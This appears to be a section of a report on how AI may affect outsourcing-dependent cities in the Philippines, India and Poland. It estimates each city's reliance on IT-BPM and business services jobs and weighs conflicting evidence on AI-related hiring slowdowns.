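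The 1.68 million jobs in the largest segment include accounting, payroll and removing harmful posts from social media, although people often call them all call-centre jobs. In the Philippine Statistics Authority's *2021 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* (2023), 55% of IT-BPM workers were in customer relationship management, the category that covers most call centres. Those workplaces averaged 1,043 workers, so a client that closes one site can put about a thousand people out of work.

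### Where the jobs are

In 2016, about 270,000 of the industry's jobs, or 24%, were outside Metro Manila, according to Manila Bulletin's *Provinces now account for 30% of BPO jobs*. The share had reached 31% by the end of 2022, when Manila Bulletin (2023) puts the number at 486,000, and 34% by the end of 2024. SunStar's *Cebu solidifies lead in IT-BPM boom* gives 34% both for all the provinces and for the Visayas, the central islands that include Cebu. Only the first can be right, because the 396,000 jobs it reports in the Visayas are 22% of the national total of 1.82 million.

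The provinces therefore had about 619,000 jobs at the end of 2024. They gained just over half of the 670,000 jobs the industry had added since 2016, but Metro Manila also grew, from about 880,000 jobs to 1.20 million. Inquirer Plus reports that employers went to the provinces because the capital was congested and expensive and they had to compete hard for staff there. Most evidently kept their Manila offices as well.

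We can estimate how much a city depends on this work by dividing its outsourced jobs by the number of people employed there. GMA News' *Unemployment in NCR slightly rose to 345,000 in 2025* reports official figures of 6.31 million people employed in Metro Manila in 2024, so the capital's 1.20 million outsourced jobs make up 19% of its employment.

Cebu's dependence on outsourcing is harder to estimate because SunStar's figures conflict. It reports just over 160,000 outsourcing jobs in Cebu, but also says Cebu has 15% of the industry's national workforce, which would be 273,000. The smaller figure may leave out neighbouring cities such as Mandaue and Lapu-Lapu. The surrounding region, Central Visayas, had 2.95 million people in work in 2024, according to SunStar's *Unemployment in CV climbs to 3.8% in 2025*. Metro Cebu has just under half of the region's population, so it probably has about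 1.42 million of its workers. Outsourcing would then employ between 11% and 19% of them.

Job numbers for Iloilo and Bacolod, also in the Visayas, have to be estimated from office leases. The Philippine Star's *Provincial pulse* (2025) reports that Iloilo had 11% of the office deals outside Metro Manila in 2024, Bacolod 8% and Metro Cebu nearly a third. If jobs are split in the same proportions, Iloilo has about 68,000 and Bacolod about 50,000. The same method gives Cebu about 200,000, which is between SunStar's two figures, but one large lease can easily distort a small city's share in a single year. The total number of people in work is also an estimate, which assumes that 43% of residents have jobs, as in the country as a whole.

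| Place | Outsourced jobs, end of 2024 | People in work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro Manila | 66% × 1.82 million = 1.20 million | 6.31 million | 19% |
| Metro Cebu | 160,000 to 273,000 | 48% × 2.95 million = 1.42 million | 11–19% |
| Iloilo and nearby towns | 11% × 619,000 = 68,000 | 43% × 1.0 million = 430,000 | 16% |
| Bacolod and nearby cities | 8% × 619,000 = 50,000 | 43% × 840,000 = 360,000 | 14% |
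| Davao Region | at most 619,000 − 396,000 = 223,000 | 2.39 million | at most 9% |

The Davao figure is an upper limit. The Visayas have 396,000 of the jobs, which leaves 223,000 for Davao, Clark and every other provincial city in Luzon and Mindanao. If Davao had 50,000 of them, they would be about 6% of the city's employment and 2% of the region's, based on the regional employment figure in Manila Bulletin's *Davao region logs fewer unemployed persons in 2025* (2026).

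Clark, a former American air base north of Manila, is in Central Luzon. In 2023, someone writing a thesis asked the Philippine Statistics Authority how many IT-BPM employees the region had. The agency could offer only general survey releases (*IT BPM*, 2023). Every 10,000 outsourced jobs at Clark would equal about 3% of employment in the neighbouring cities of Angeles and Mabalacat.

Metro Manila is probably the most dependent of these places on outsourcing, and it has almost twice as many outsourcing jobs as all the provinces together. But the official figure counts people where they live, and many who work in the capital commute from outside it. If a fifth of its outsourcing staff commute, the industry employs 15% of Metro Manila's working residents, and Cebu or Iloilo could be more dependent. Iloilo's share depends even more on where the boundary is drawn, since 68,000 jobs would equal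 about a third of the workers who live in the city itself.

A laid-off worker in Cebu would also have fewer large employers to turn to. Businesses in the official survey employed 629,930 people across Central Visayas (Villa 2024, *CV total employment decline in 2022*). Even the lower figure of 160,000 outsourced jobs is about a quarter of that. Most of the region's other workers farm, work for themselves or work in businesses too small or informal for the survey.

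### Why the official count is so much lower

For 2021, the statistics agency counted 849,058 IT-BPM workers and IBPAP counted 1.45 million. The difference of about 600,000 was larger than the industry's whole workforce outside Metro Manila.

The agency's narrower definition is part of the explanation. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *2019 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* selects industries from only two sectors: information and communication, and administrative and support services. It may therefore miss company-owned centres, such as a foreign bank's loan-processing office. The survey also covers only formal businesses.

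But the definition can hardly account for all 600,000. IBPAP put only 270,000 jobs in global capability centres even in 2025, and some of those must fall within the official definition. Average revenue per worker in 2021 works out at about $20,000 in both the official survey, at 49 pesos to the dollar, and IBPAP's totals, so the two counts seem to cover similar jobs in different numbers of companies. Either the agency misses many outsourcing companies or IBPAP overestimates how many there are.

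Some evidence suggests that the official count is too low. According to slides published by Liveable Cities, IT-BPM companies in the country's economic zones provide almost 970,000 direct jobs, more than the agency found in the whole country in 2021. However, the Philippine Statistics Authority's *2022 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* found 1,364,700 workers in all administrative and support services, which include security guards, cleaners and travel agents as well as call centres. IBPAP's figure for IT-BPM alone that year was 1.57 million, so many of its jobs must be in other sectors or in companies the survey missed.

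The two counts have long disagreed. In 2016 the Philippine Statistics Authority counted 609,848 workers, 53% of IBPAP's figure, and in both 2019 and 2021 its count was 59% of IBPAP's. In 2022 the two also disagreed about growth, which makes the trend uncertain as well as the level. Official employment rose by 0.7%, as The Manila Times (2025) reported, while IBPAP's figure rose by 8%.

If the official count is right and the difference is the same everywhere, each city's share falls by about 41%. Metro Manila's drops from 19% to 11%, Metro Cebu's to between 7% and 11%, Iloilo's to 9% and Bacolod's to 8%. The ranking stays the same, and so does Metro Manila's location quotient of about 5, because the national share falls in the same proportion.

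### How exposed are Filipino workers?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025) applies the IMF's exposure and complementarity scores to the Philippine labour force survey of October 2022. The survey covers more than 180,000 people, about 80,000 of them working in 436 occupations. The paper classes an occupation as high in exposure or complementarity if its score on that measure is above the median.

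Cucio and Hennig found that 36% of workers were in highly exposed occupations. This included 22% of all workers whose jobs were also high in complementarity, such as teaching and management, where AI is more likely to help. The other 14% had jobs with low complementarity, such as customer service, accounting and clerical work, and Cucio and Hennig consider them at risk of displacement. Outsourcing had the largest proportion of these at-risk jobs of any service industry, because 73% of its workers were contact-centre information clerks.

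The 14% is about 7 million people. Outsourcing workers are only about 3% of the workforce in the study, so even if all of them were at risk, they would make up roughly a fifth of that group. Many of the others are clerks in government offices, which have no American clients pushing for lower prices. Outsourcing workers are therefore likely to feel the effects sooner than other people with the same scores.

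The cut-off also means that the 14% measures how many Filipinos hold the relatively exposed jobs, not how much of their work AI can do. "High" means above the median, so about half of all occupations would count as highly exposed however good or bad AI was.

Cucio and Hennig warn that their estimates are a snapshot, and that workers may retrain or find jobs that don't exist yet. They also used American descriptions of each occupation, which they think makes their estimates conservative because jobs in developing countries may be more routine. But Gmyrek and colleagues concluded that standard scores exaggerate exposure in poorer countries.

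### Has AI already cost jobs?

The signals conflict:

- Employment in contact centres and business processes rose from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, according to Quiambao (2026), in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*.
- Job postings for call-centre and IT workers in 2024 were less than half their level in late 2022, as Bjurman Bergman and Wang found.
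- In an IBPAP survey for 2024–25, 8% of firms reported job losses because of AI and 13% reported gains.
- The industry's target for 2028 was 2.5 million jobs. IBPAP now expects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, according to Quiambao (2026), in *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*.

The fall in postings is hard to reconcile with the industry's growth, though it looks alarming, particularly because postings for shop assistants held up. IBPAP's figures show the industry adding about 120,000 jobs in both 2022 and 2024. If 30% of staff left each year (an assumed figure), employers hired about 555,000 people in 2022, including replacements. For hiring to have halved by 2024 with the same job growth, attrition would have had to drop to 9%, which is implausibly low for call centres. Employers probably advertised less for each person they hired, or late 2022 was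 an unusual peak. Postings also began falling in early 2023, too soon after ChatGPT's release for many clients to have changed their contracts.

The firm survey is weak evidence in the other direction. It reports the share of firms rather than jobs, so a company with 50 staff apparently counts as much as a very large one. Concentrix employs about 100,000 people in the Philippines and Accenture 85,000, together a tenth of the industry. If those two cut jobs while a dozen small software companies hired, the survey could still show more gains than losses. Another 29% of firms reported no change in the structure of their workforce.

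Job losses might begin in medical coding. Some coding firms told Bjurman Bergman and Wang in interviews that they would have to cut staff by 15% in 2025 unless they won new clients. Employment in health care services still rose from about 190,000 in 2024 to 200,000 in 2025, so growth elsewhere more than offset any cuts these firms made.

The industry's growth refutes the prediction that call-centre employment would have collapsed by now, but it doesn't rule out AI displacing workers, because a growing total can hide losses. SunStar reported a forecast of 1.76 million contact-centre jobs for 2025, about 140,000 more than in 2024, but the industry added 60,000. The total would have grown by that amount if new contracts had created 140,000 jobs and AI had removed 80,000, or if clients had ordered less than expected and AI had removed none.

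J.C. Punongbayan makes a similar point about the 2028 target in The Straits Times. Reaching 2.5 million jobs would take growth of about 9.6% a year from 2025, while 2.14 million needs about 4%, close to the latest rate. He therefore sees the cut partly as a correction of an ambitious target. But the original plan was not obviously unrealistic, since it required growth of about 8% a year from 2022, which the industry achieved in 2023 and nearly achieved in 2024. It fell well behind only in 2025. The new range also allows for a small decline, to 1.85 million jobs, 40,000 fewer than in 2025.

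IBPAP forecasts 1.94 million jobs for 2026, slightly below its roadmap target of 1.97 million, which Ayeng (2026) reports in *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast*. IBPAP's departing head, Jack Madrid, has said the strategy is now to develop skills for AI and more valuable work instead of adding staff, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026).

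Official figures for Metro Manila are weaker than the industry's. GMA News reports that in 2025 the number of clerical workers fell by 25,000 and the number of workers aged 15–24 fell from 570,000 to 511,000. AI would be expected to affect these groups first, but the clerical figure includes government offices and shops, and youth employment fell mostly because fewer young people were in the labour force. In Central Visayas, where the youth employment rate fell by two percentage points, officials blamed mismatched skills and natural disasters.

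Some workers may have lost their income while their employers still count them as staff. John Kyle Enero of the workers' organisation BIEN Pilipinas says in *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026) that the group has documented plans to introduce AI that involve suspending workers, known as putting them on "floating status". BIEN campaigns against the practice and gives no total, so its account is evidence that this happens but does not show how common it is.

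The evidence fits a modest slowdown in hiring better than either mass displacement or no effect. AI could account for anywhere from a negligible share of the slowdown to most of it.

### Who depends on the industry

Outsourcing jobs pay well by Philippine standards. In the official survey, annual compensation averaged 440,411 pesos in 2021, or about 1,700 pesos per working day. In Cucio and Hennig's data for 2022, basic pay of 700 pesos a day put an employee in the best-paid fifth. The comparison is rough, because compensation includes benefits and the average includes well-paid programmers. Even so, many people who lost a call-centre job would struggle to match their pay.

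Only about 15% of applicants get one of these jobs, according to Bjurman Bergman and Wang, and firms expect to raise their standards as AI takes over the simple calls. Cucio and Hennig find that women, graduates and people in cities are the most exposed. Young workers are about as exposed as older ones, but fewer of them have management jobs in which AI is likely to assist them.

The industry's revenue equalled 7% to 8% of GDP in 2023, nearly as much as Filipinos abroad sent home. Remittances go straight to families, while most contact-centre companies are foreign-owned and can send their profits abroad. In the 2021 survey, pay was 44% of revenue. If that share was still the same in 2025, workers received about $18 billion of the industry's $40.3 billion in revenue. A 10% fall in both revenue and pay would then reduce the country's foreign earnings by up to $4 billion and workers' pay by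 $1.8 billion.

Landlords and developers also rely on outsourcing companies, especially in smaller cities. Iloilo gained about 103,600 square metres of new office space in 2024, according to The Philippine Star. If each desk takes six square metres, that space fits about 17,000 desks, or one for every four of the city's estimated outsourced jobs. Even an employer that shrinks only through attrition needs less space when its lease ends.

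Most of the clients are in the United States. North America provides 65–70% of IBPAP's market, and in the official survey, 64% of foreign revenue in 2021 came from the United States. A recession there, or one of the American bills against offshoring, would hit Manila, Cebu and Iloilo at the same time. *IBPAP forms coalition to seek new investors beyond US market* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) reports that IBPAP joined property developers, banks and others in September 2026 in a coalition to attract companies from elsewhere. New clients in Europe or Australia would make the industry less vulnerable to American politics, but those clients can buy the same AI agents as American companies.

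## India: Bengaluru, Hyderabad, Pune and the other IT cities

India's technology industry provides only about 1.2% of the country's jobs, but probably at least a quarter of jobs in Bengaluru. The industry was still growing in early 2026, but its biggest contractors had almost stopped adding staff, and about two-thirds of employers in one survey said they were hiring fewer people because of AI.

### Where the jobs are

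The trade body Nasscom estimates that the industry employed 5.82 million people in the financial year to March 2025 and 5.95 million in the next, according to DQIndia's *Nasscom outlook*. These figures cover software products and engineering design as well as IT services and back-office work. Exports bring in about four-fifths of revenue, so most of these people work for clients abroad.

Deloitte's *Emerging technology hubs of India* (2023), which Nasscom helped produce, lists seven main hubs: Bengaluru, Chennai, Hyderabad, Kolkata, Mumbai, Pune and the Delhi region. Smaller cities had 11–15% of technology staff. If that share still holds, they have 650,000 to 890,000 technology jobs, and the seven hubs have about 5.2 million.

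The 5.2 million are harder to divide among the seven. The recruitment company Randstad Digital has published shares of 36% for Bengaluru, 16% for Hyderabad and 14% for Pune, but reports differ on what these shares measure. Singh's *Tier-2 cities outpace metros in India's latest tech hiring trends* describes them as shares of all the sector's jobs. IT Brief India's *AI, security skills reshape tech jobs across India's cities* (2025) says Bengaluru has 36% of the demand for specialists in fields such as AI, cloud computing and security, and CIO and Leader's *AI Governance, Prompt Engineering and Generative AI Lead India's Next Wave* also describes the figure as demand.

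The city shares almost certainly describe demand, measured by vacancies, rather than employment. Singh puts India's digital workforce at 14.67 million, and Bengaluru's 36% of that would be 5.3 million people, more than everyone in work in the city. Vacancies are an unreliable guide to jobs because a city where employers are expanding, or where staff often leave, advertises more posts than its size would suggest.

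Another comparison gives a rough minimum of 1.3 million jobs for Bengaluru. India Briefing's *Indian Cities Outpace Major Global Destinations in Tech Talent and Labor Index* reports that Bengaluru has nearly twice as many technology professionals as Hyderabad, its closest rival. If each of the other six hubs had exactly half as many jobs as Bengaluru, Bengaluru would have a quarter of the 5.2 million, and if any of them had fewer, Bengaluru's share would be larger.

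The table compares this even split with one that follows Randstad's vacancy shares and divides the remainder equally among the last four hubs. It uses rounded metropolitan populations and assumes that 35% of residents have jobs, roughly the national rate.

| City | People in work | Technology jobs, even split | Technology jobs, by vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru | 4.9 million | 1.3 million (26%) | 2.1 million (44%) |
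| Hyderabad | 3.9 million | 650,000 (17%) | 960,000 (25%) |
| Pune | 2.6 million | 650,000 (25%) | 810,000 (31%) |
| Chennai | 4.2 million | 650,000 (15%) | 320,000 (8%) |
| Kolkata | 5.6 million | 650,000 (12%) | 320,000 (6%) |
| Mumbai | 7.7 million | 650,000 (8%) | 320,000 (4%) |
| Delhi region | 12.3 million | 650,000 (5%) | 320,000 (3%) |

Bengaluru's share of India's technology jobs is probably between the two estimates of 26% and 44%, since the higher figure would leave surprisingly few jobs for Chennai and Delhi. Even at 26%, about a fifth of the city's workers would depend on foreign clients, about the same share as in Metro Manila. Pune may be nearly as dependent as Bengaluru because its workforce is much smaller. Mumbai and Delhi could lose as many technology jobs as Pune with far less effect on their economies.

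Technology services contribute nearly 7% of India's GDP, according to *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026) by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. If the industry employs 1.2% of the country's workers, its average worker produces nearly six times as much as the average Indian worker. A city that loses 10,000 of these jobs therefore loses much more spending than one that loses 10,000 typical Indian jobs.

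### Exposed states and exposed graduates

Ahmed and colleagues ranked Maharashtra (home to Mumbai and Pune), Karnataka (Bengaluru), Telangana (Hyderabad), Goa and Kerala among the Indian states most exposed to AI. Bihar, Jharkhand, Chhattisgarh and Uttar Pradesh were among the least exposed. Goa has none of the seven hubs, so the ranking must also reflect other kinds of office work.

Uttar Pradesh's average score is a poor guide to exposure in Noida, one of the Delhi region's main IT centres. The state has more than 200 million people, so Noida's offices barely affect the score, even though a programmer there is as exposed as one in Bengaluru.

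Employment in some of the most exposed occupations grew strongly between 2018 and 2025. India added 2.4 million software, database and network professionals and 740,000 keyboard operators, a group that includes typists and data-entry clerks. But this period includes the pandemic boom in technology spending and ends before the AI agents of 2026.

Exposure also differs by caste. Mishra (2026), in *The Privilege of Exposure*, compared about 83,000 employed graduates in India's 2025 labour force survey. Scheduled Caste graduates held jobs about a quarter of a standard deviation less exposed than those of upper-caste graduates of similar age in the same district. For Scheduled Tribe graduates, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation. Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes are official categories for groups that have long faced exclusion, including people once called untouchable.

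Much of the gap arises because many of these graduates never get an office job. About 25% of Scheduled Caste graduates and 32% of Scheduled Tribe graduates work on farms or in basic manual jobs such as construction labour, compared with 12% of upper-caste graduates. Among those who work in offices, a smaller share are in software or finance. Software developers make up 5.3% of upper-caste graduates and 2.1% of Scheduled Caste graduates.

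Salaried graduates earn about 22% more for each standard deviation of exposure on Felten's scale. Mishra therefore expects AI to widen the earnings gap between castes. The gap would widen if AI makes exposed workers more productive and employers raise their pay. If employers replace them instead, upper-caste graduates would bear more of the direct losses. The pay premium doesn't show which will happen, because it reflects only current pay. The premium also disappears in the most automatable clerical jobs.

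### Did exposed contractors hire less?

*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) follows 13 listed Indian IT companies from 2010 to 2025. It gives each company an exposure score by averaging Eloundou's scores across its lines of business, then tests whether the more exposed companies grew more slowly after ChatGPT appeared. In simplified form, the equation is

ln L_it − ln L_i,t−1 = α_i + δ_t + β(x_i × Post_t) + ε_it

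L_it is company i's staff in year t, x_i is its exposure, and Post_t is 1 after the 2022 shock and 0 before. As before, α_i is a company's usual growth, δ_t is anything that affected all the companies that year, and ε_it is whatever is left unexplained. β is the extra change in growth at more exposed companies.

On simple averages, staff growth at highly exposed companies fell from 8.3% a year before the shock to 3.1% after it. Less exposed companies, which mainly do engineering design, kept adding staff at about 7.7% a year.

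The equation's estimate is much less certain. Across the full sample, a company one standard deviation more exposed grew only 0.4 percentage points more slowly, a result too imprecise to rule out zero. In the better-quality data alone, the effect is about 4 points and statistically significant. The earlier wave of cloud computing and machine learning in 2015–16 had no such effect, so exposed companies don't seem to suffer from every new technology.

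The result is suggestive, but 13 companies is a small sample. Engineering firms also have different customers from firms that run banks' software, so a slump in banks' spending after the pandemic could produce the same pattern. The study's interpretation is that AI is assisting workers rather than displacing them. But if AI did cause the slowdown in hiring, it has displaced the people who would otherwise have been hired.

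### What employers say

The Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a think tank in Delhi, surveyed employers in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026 (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026, *AI and Jobs*). About 65% of the 651 respondents said their organisation was hiring fewer people because of AI, and 24% said it was hiring more.

Entry-level employment changed the most. Over the previous two years, 55% of respondents had reduced it and 35% had increased it. For mid-level staff, 42% reported increases and 25% reported reductions, while 82% reported no change in senior staff. Data entry and other clerical or back-office work was the most common answer to a question about which jobs or skills were in decline across the industry, appearing in 227 of about 595 usable answers. Manual software testing was second, with 105.

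OpenAI supported the study, and the idea came from discussions with its staff. ICRIER says it takes no corporate money with a mandate outside its own research agenda. The report, subtitled *This Time Is No Different*, argues that AI will eventually create more jobs than it destroys, a conclusion that suits OpenAI. The hiring results are less favorable to AI, so OpenAI's support seems less likely to have shaped them.

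A bigger problem is that this survey, like the Philippine industry's, counts answers rather than jobs, so "less hiring" could mean one fewer hire or thousands. Managers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway because orders were weak. The survey is still good evidence that slower hiring is widespread.

### Are the big contractors growing or shrinking?

India's five largest IT contractors are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports that they added a net 16,055 staff between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. At about the same time, Mathrubhumi's *Indian IT Headcount Falls 3% in 2026 as Exits Outpace New Hires* (2026) reports figures from the staffing firm Xpheno that showed headcount falling.

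The gain of 16,055 is only about 1% of the five companies' staff, who numbered about 1.54 million in December 2025, according to figures in DQIndia's *Top Indian IT firms see net loss of nearly 3,000 employees*. It follows a fall of 7,389 in the year to March 2026, which IANS's *Top IT firms' hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000* attributes largely to layoffs at TCS. Over the 18 months, the five companies grew by about 8,700 people, or 0.6%.

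Both reports can be true because they cover different people. Xpheno's figure is for IT and engineering departments, while the companies report all their staff worldwide. If a contractor lost 500 programmers in Pune but hired a total of 600 claims clerks in India and salespeople in Texas, Xpheno would record a fall and the company a rise of 100. The reports may also cover different periods. ANI's *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026) describes a fall between April and June, but HCLTech added staff in the following three months.

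The 3% loss is unlikely to apply to the whole industry. The five companies employ about a quarter of its workers. If they gained 16,000 staff while the industry lost 3%, all other employers must have lost about 195,000, or 4.4% of their staff. Nasscom's count was still rising in the year to March 2026, although it published that figure in February, before the year ended.

Neeti Sharma of TeamLease Digital, another staffing firm, gave Business Standard a similar figure for a different measure, a 3% fall in overall IT *hiring*. Hiring can fall while a company grows. For example, if 80 people leave each year and the company recruits 97 instead of 100, it still gains 17.

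Sharma also said layoffs were outpacing replacement hiring among people with 5 to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and basic support. This is hard to reconcile with the ICRIER survey, in which mid-level jobs did best. Perhaps employers want more mid-level staff overall but fewer in these specialities. Companies were still hiring graduates, and Infosys expects to hire 20,000 and TCS 25,000 in the year to March 2027. A new graduate costs a contractor less than someone with ten years' experience, and may be just as able to check an AI agent's routine work.

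Vacancy figures show no clear trend either. The Week's *India's active tech talent demand hits 28-month low in June* (2026) attributes the low largely to uncertainty in the United States, including over work visas. Two months later, IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) reported that demand for technology work was 10% higher than a year earlier, even though entry-level IT hiring had eased. Both reports describe traditional IT services as weaker than the rest of the tech job market.

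### Capability centres and the smaller cities

The industry's job growth now comes from employers other than the big contractors. According to Nasscom, the industry added 135,000 jobs in the year to March 2026, while the five largest contractors lost 7,389. Other employers, including smaller contractors, software companies and foreign companies' global capability centres, must therefore have added about 142,000. According to IANS's *India's IT job demand touches 1.8 million in 2025*, capability centres and software product companies drove that demand.

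Capability centres help the largest cities most. IANS reports that a few big cities, led by Bengaluru and then Hyderabad, had 88–90% of demand for IT staff in 2025. An American bank that moves work from a Hyderabad contractor to its own capability centre there may keep most of the jobs in the city, and might also use the centre for new work. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* reports that about 70% of new centres listed AI skills among their three greatest needs.

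Jobs in company-owned capability centres are still at risk. A bank that owns a centre keeps everything it saves by using AI there, so it has at least as much reason to automate as a contractor paid for results. It can also shrink the centre without waiting for a contract to end. A city with 50 capability centres is still safer than one that depends on a single contractor, because the centres' owners are in different industries and are unlikely to all cut jobs at once.

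Smaller cities have fewer of these centres and more of the work that AI agents do best. According to Deloitte, the contractor Conneqt had more than 15,000 of its 37,000 staff in smaller cities, including Indore and Guwahati, doing customer service and back-office work. AGS Health, which codes medical records and bills American insurers, had expanded from Chennai and Hyderabad to places such as Vellore and Tirupati. Wages in these smaller cities are 25–30% lower than in the big hubs and rents are about half as high, so automation saves less per job. But if a centre closes, its workers have few similar employers nearby.

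They are also less likely to leave voluntarily, which Deloitte presents as an advantage for employers. In the main hubs, 25–30% of staff left each year. At 30% attrition, a centre that stopped hiring would shrink by a third in 14 months. If attrition in a smaller city were 10%, the same reduction would take nearly four years, so an employer that wanted to cut jobs faster would have to lay people off.

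The evidence conflicts on whether work is spreading to smaller cities. In Singh's article, hiring grew by 25% in smaller cities and 10% in the largest ones. But IANS reported that smaller cities accounted for 10–12% of demand in 2025, which is no higher than their 11–15% share of staff in 2023. If both are right, smaller cities are growing fast, but from such a low base that the distribution of work across the country has hardly changed.

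### NITI Aayog's scenarios for 2031

NITI Aayog's *Roadmap*, written with Nasscom and the consultancy BCG, says India could lose 1.5 million technology jobs by 2031 or create up to 4 million. Its starting count of technology jobs is wider than Nasscom's usual one because it includes technology staff in banks, shops and other industries. It counts customer service jobs separately.

| | 2023 | 2031, worst case | 2031, best case |
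|---|---|---|---|
| Technology jobs | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Customer service jobs | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

The headline numbers don't quite match the scenarios. In the best case, the two groups together gain 2.6 million to 3.6 million jobs, not 4 million. The 4 million figure may come from the gap between the best and worst cases for technology jobs, which is also 4 million. In the worst case, the two groups together lose 1.7 million to 2.7 million jobs.

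The technology scenarios depend mainly on two assumptions. NITI Aayog expects IT services revenue to grow by 3–9% a year and the price that clients pay for each full-time worker to rise by 5–8%. If revenue grows at rate g and revenue per worker at rate q, employment grows at

(1 + g) / (1 + q) − 1

Employment falls by 4.6% a year under the slowest revenue growth and the fastest rise in price per worker, and rises by 3.8% a year under the opposite combination. Over eight years, a base of 7.75 million jobs would become between 5.3 million and 10.5 million, close to NITI Aayog's range. With both assumptions at their midpoints, employment barely changes.

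Recent figures fall between the extremes. Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) forecast 6.1% revenue growth for the whole industry in the year to March 2026. Employment rose by 2.3%, so revenue per worker rose by about 3.7%, less than NITI Aayog assumes. The contractors' revenue is growing more slowly, at 2–4% according to an analyst quoted by Business Standard. If their revenue grew by 3% a year and revenue per worker by 5%, they would lose about 2% of their jobs each year.

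NITI Aayog says the outcome depends on whether India acts quickly to teach AI skills, and recommends a national training programme. Better training could help Indian companies win new kinds of work. But the scenarios' most important assumption is how much foreign clients will spend, and the Indian government has little control over that. The scenarios also give no figures for individual cities. A national gain of 2 million jobs in AI engineering and data centres could still leave Indore or Vellore with fewer jobs than today.

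### The towns that send graduates

Cuts to graduate hiring in Bengaluru also affect towns hundreds of miles away. Colleges in smaller towns produce about 60% of India's graduates, and Outlook Business' *India Tech Industry Decentralising To 26 Cities From 7 Major Hubs* reports that about 30% of these graduates move to the biggest cities for work. So about 18 of every 100 new graduates move from a smaller town to a big city. If the 40 who studied in big cities all look for work there, graduates from smaller towns make up about 31% of the new graduates looking for work in those cities (18 of 58).

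If contractors recruited evenly from this group and hired 10,000 fewer people, about 3,100 of those who missed out would be from smaller towns. Layoff figures would not include them, because they would never have been hired. Their families might have borrowed to pay the fees and counted on money sent home from Bengaluru. Local engineering colleges could lose students too, since many families choose them for the prospect of an IT job.

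Hiring could stay low for years. Aditya Jhaver of the credit-rating agency Crisil said in *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha G, 2026) that large-scale recruitment was unlikely to return even if contractors' revenue grew by more than 10% a year again, because clients now want the same results from fewer people.

The alternatives for these graduates are often poor. Ahmed and colleagues found that the extra pay for a college degree or diploma shrank by 4 percentage points between 2018 and 2025. In the 2025 survey data Mishra used, 18% of all employed graduates were already working on farms or in basic manual jobs.

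## Eastern Europe: shared service centres and software cities

Business services provide almost a fifth of the jobs in Kraków, about the same share as outsourcing provides in Metro Manila. Redundancy notices in Kraków rose every year from 2022 to 2025. AI is one cause, but when a reason is given for cuts at service centres, it is more often a move to India than AI.

### Poland's half a million jobs

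Poland has the region's largest business services industry. *Business services sector sets the development path for Polish economy*, by the trade body ABSL, puts employment at about half a million, or 7.8% of jobs in the enterprise sector, a category that excludes the smallest firms and most public services. In March 2026, 1,303 companies ran 2,179 centres, so the average centre had about 230 staff. Closing a Philippine call centre usually does more damage, because the average one has more than 1,000.

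The Polish industry has more or less stopped growing. XYZ's *Five trends shaping modern business services centers in Poland* reports Pro Progressio's forecast that employment would fall for the first time in 2025, by about 1%, or 5,000 jobs. Only 0.5% of managers now see a talent shortage as a serious problem. ABSL presents this as a strength, but the figure also suggests that employers have few vacancies they struggle to fill.

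Exports still rose by 14% in 2025, from $42.3 billion to $48.4 billion. ABSL attributes this to more complex and valuable work. Some of the increase probably came from the dollar's fall that year, which raised the dollar value of anything billed in zlotys or euros. Exports per employee are also hard to interpret. ABSL put them at $64,300 for 2024 in one report, but its next report implies up to $86,700 for the same year.

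### Which cities depend on it most

An economist interviewed by Radio Kraków estimated that the industry has about 100,000 jobs in the city. *Krakowskie Obserwatorium Rynku Pracy* (2026), from the municipal labour office (Grodzki Urząd Pracy w Krakowie), puts total employment there at 528,915 in August 2025. ABSL counts about 71,000 business services jobs in Wrocław, and ABSL's *Warsaw strengthens its position as a key hub for business services* gives 111,200 for Warsaw. The table estimates total employment in Wrocław and Warsaw from populations of 670,000 and 1.86 million, assuming 0.66 jobs per resident, as in Kraków.

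| City | Business services jobs | All jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraków | 100,000 | 529,000 | 19% |
| Wrocław | 71,000 | 0.66 × 670,000 = 442,000 | 16% |
| Warsaw | 111,200 | 0.66 × 1.86 million = 1.23 million | 9% |

Warsaw's true share is probably lower, because commuters give a capital more jobs per resident. Kraków's may be lower too, because the official total counts jobs where the employer is registered and so leaves out the Kraków staff of companies registered in Warsaw. If it left out 50,000 jobs, Kraków's share would be 17%.

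Tomasz Brzostowski, a business services specialist, writes in the labour office's bulletin that almost half of enterprise-sector employees in Kraków work in business services. The enterprise sector excludes schools, hospitals, government offices and small firms, so the industry's share of all jobs in the city is lower. That share is still about six times the national share of about 3%, which gives Kraków a location quotient of about 6, slightly above Metro Manila's.

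### Romania, Bulgaria and Czechia

Estimates for the neighbouring countries are rougher. Around 2023–24, Romania had about 200,000 IT workers, more than half of them in Bucharest. Bulgaria had about 100,000 people in IT and business services, mostly in Sofia, and Czechia had perhaps 150,000 to 200,000, mainly in Prague, Brno and Ostrava. Trade bodies define the industry differently. ANIS in Romania represents software companies, while AIBEST in Bulgaria also covers outsourced customer service and back-office work. The employment figures are too old to show how the AI agents of 2026 have affected the industry.

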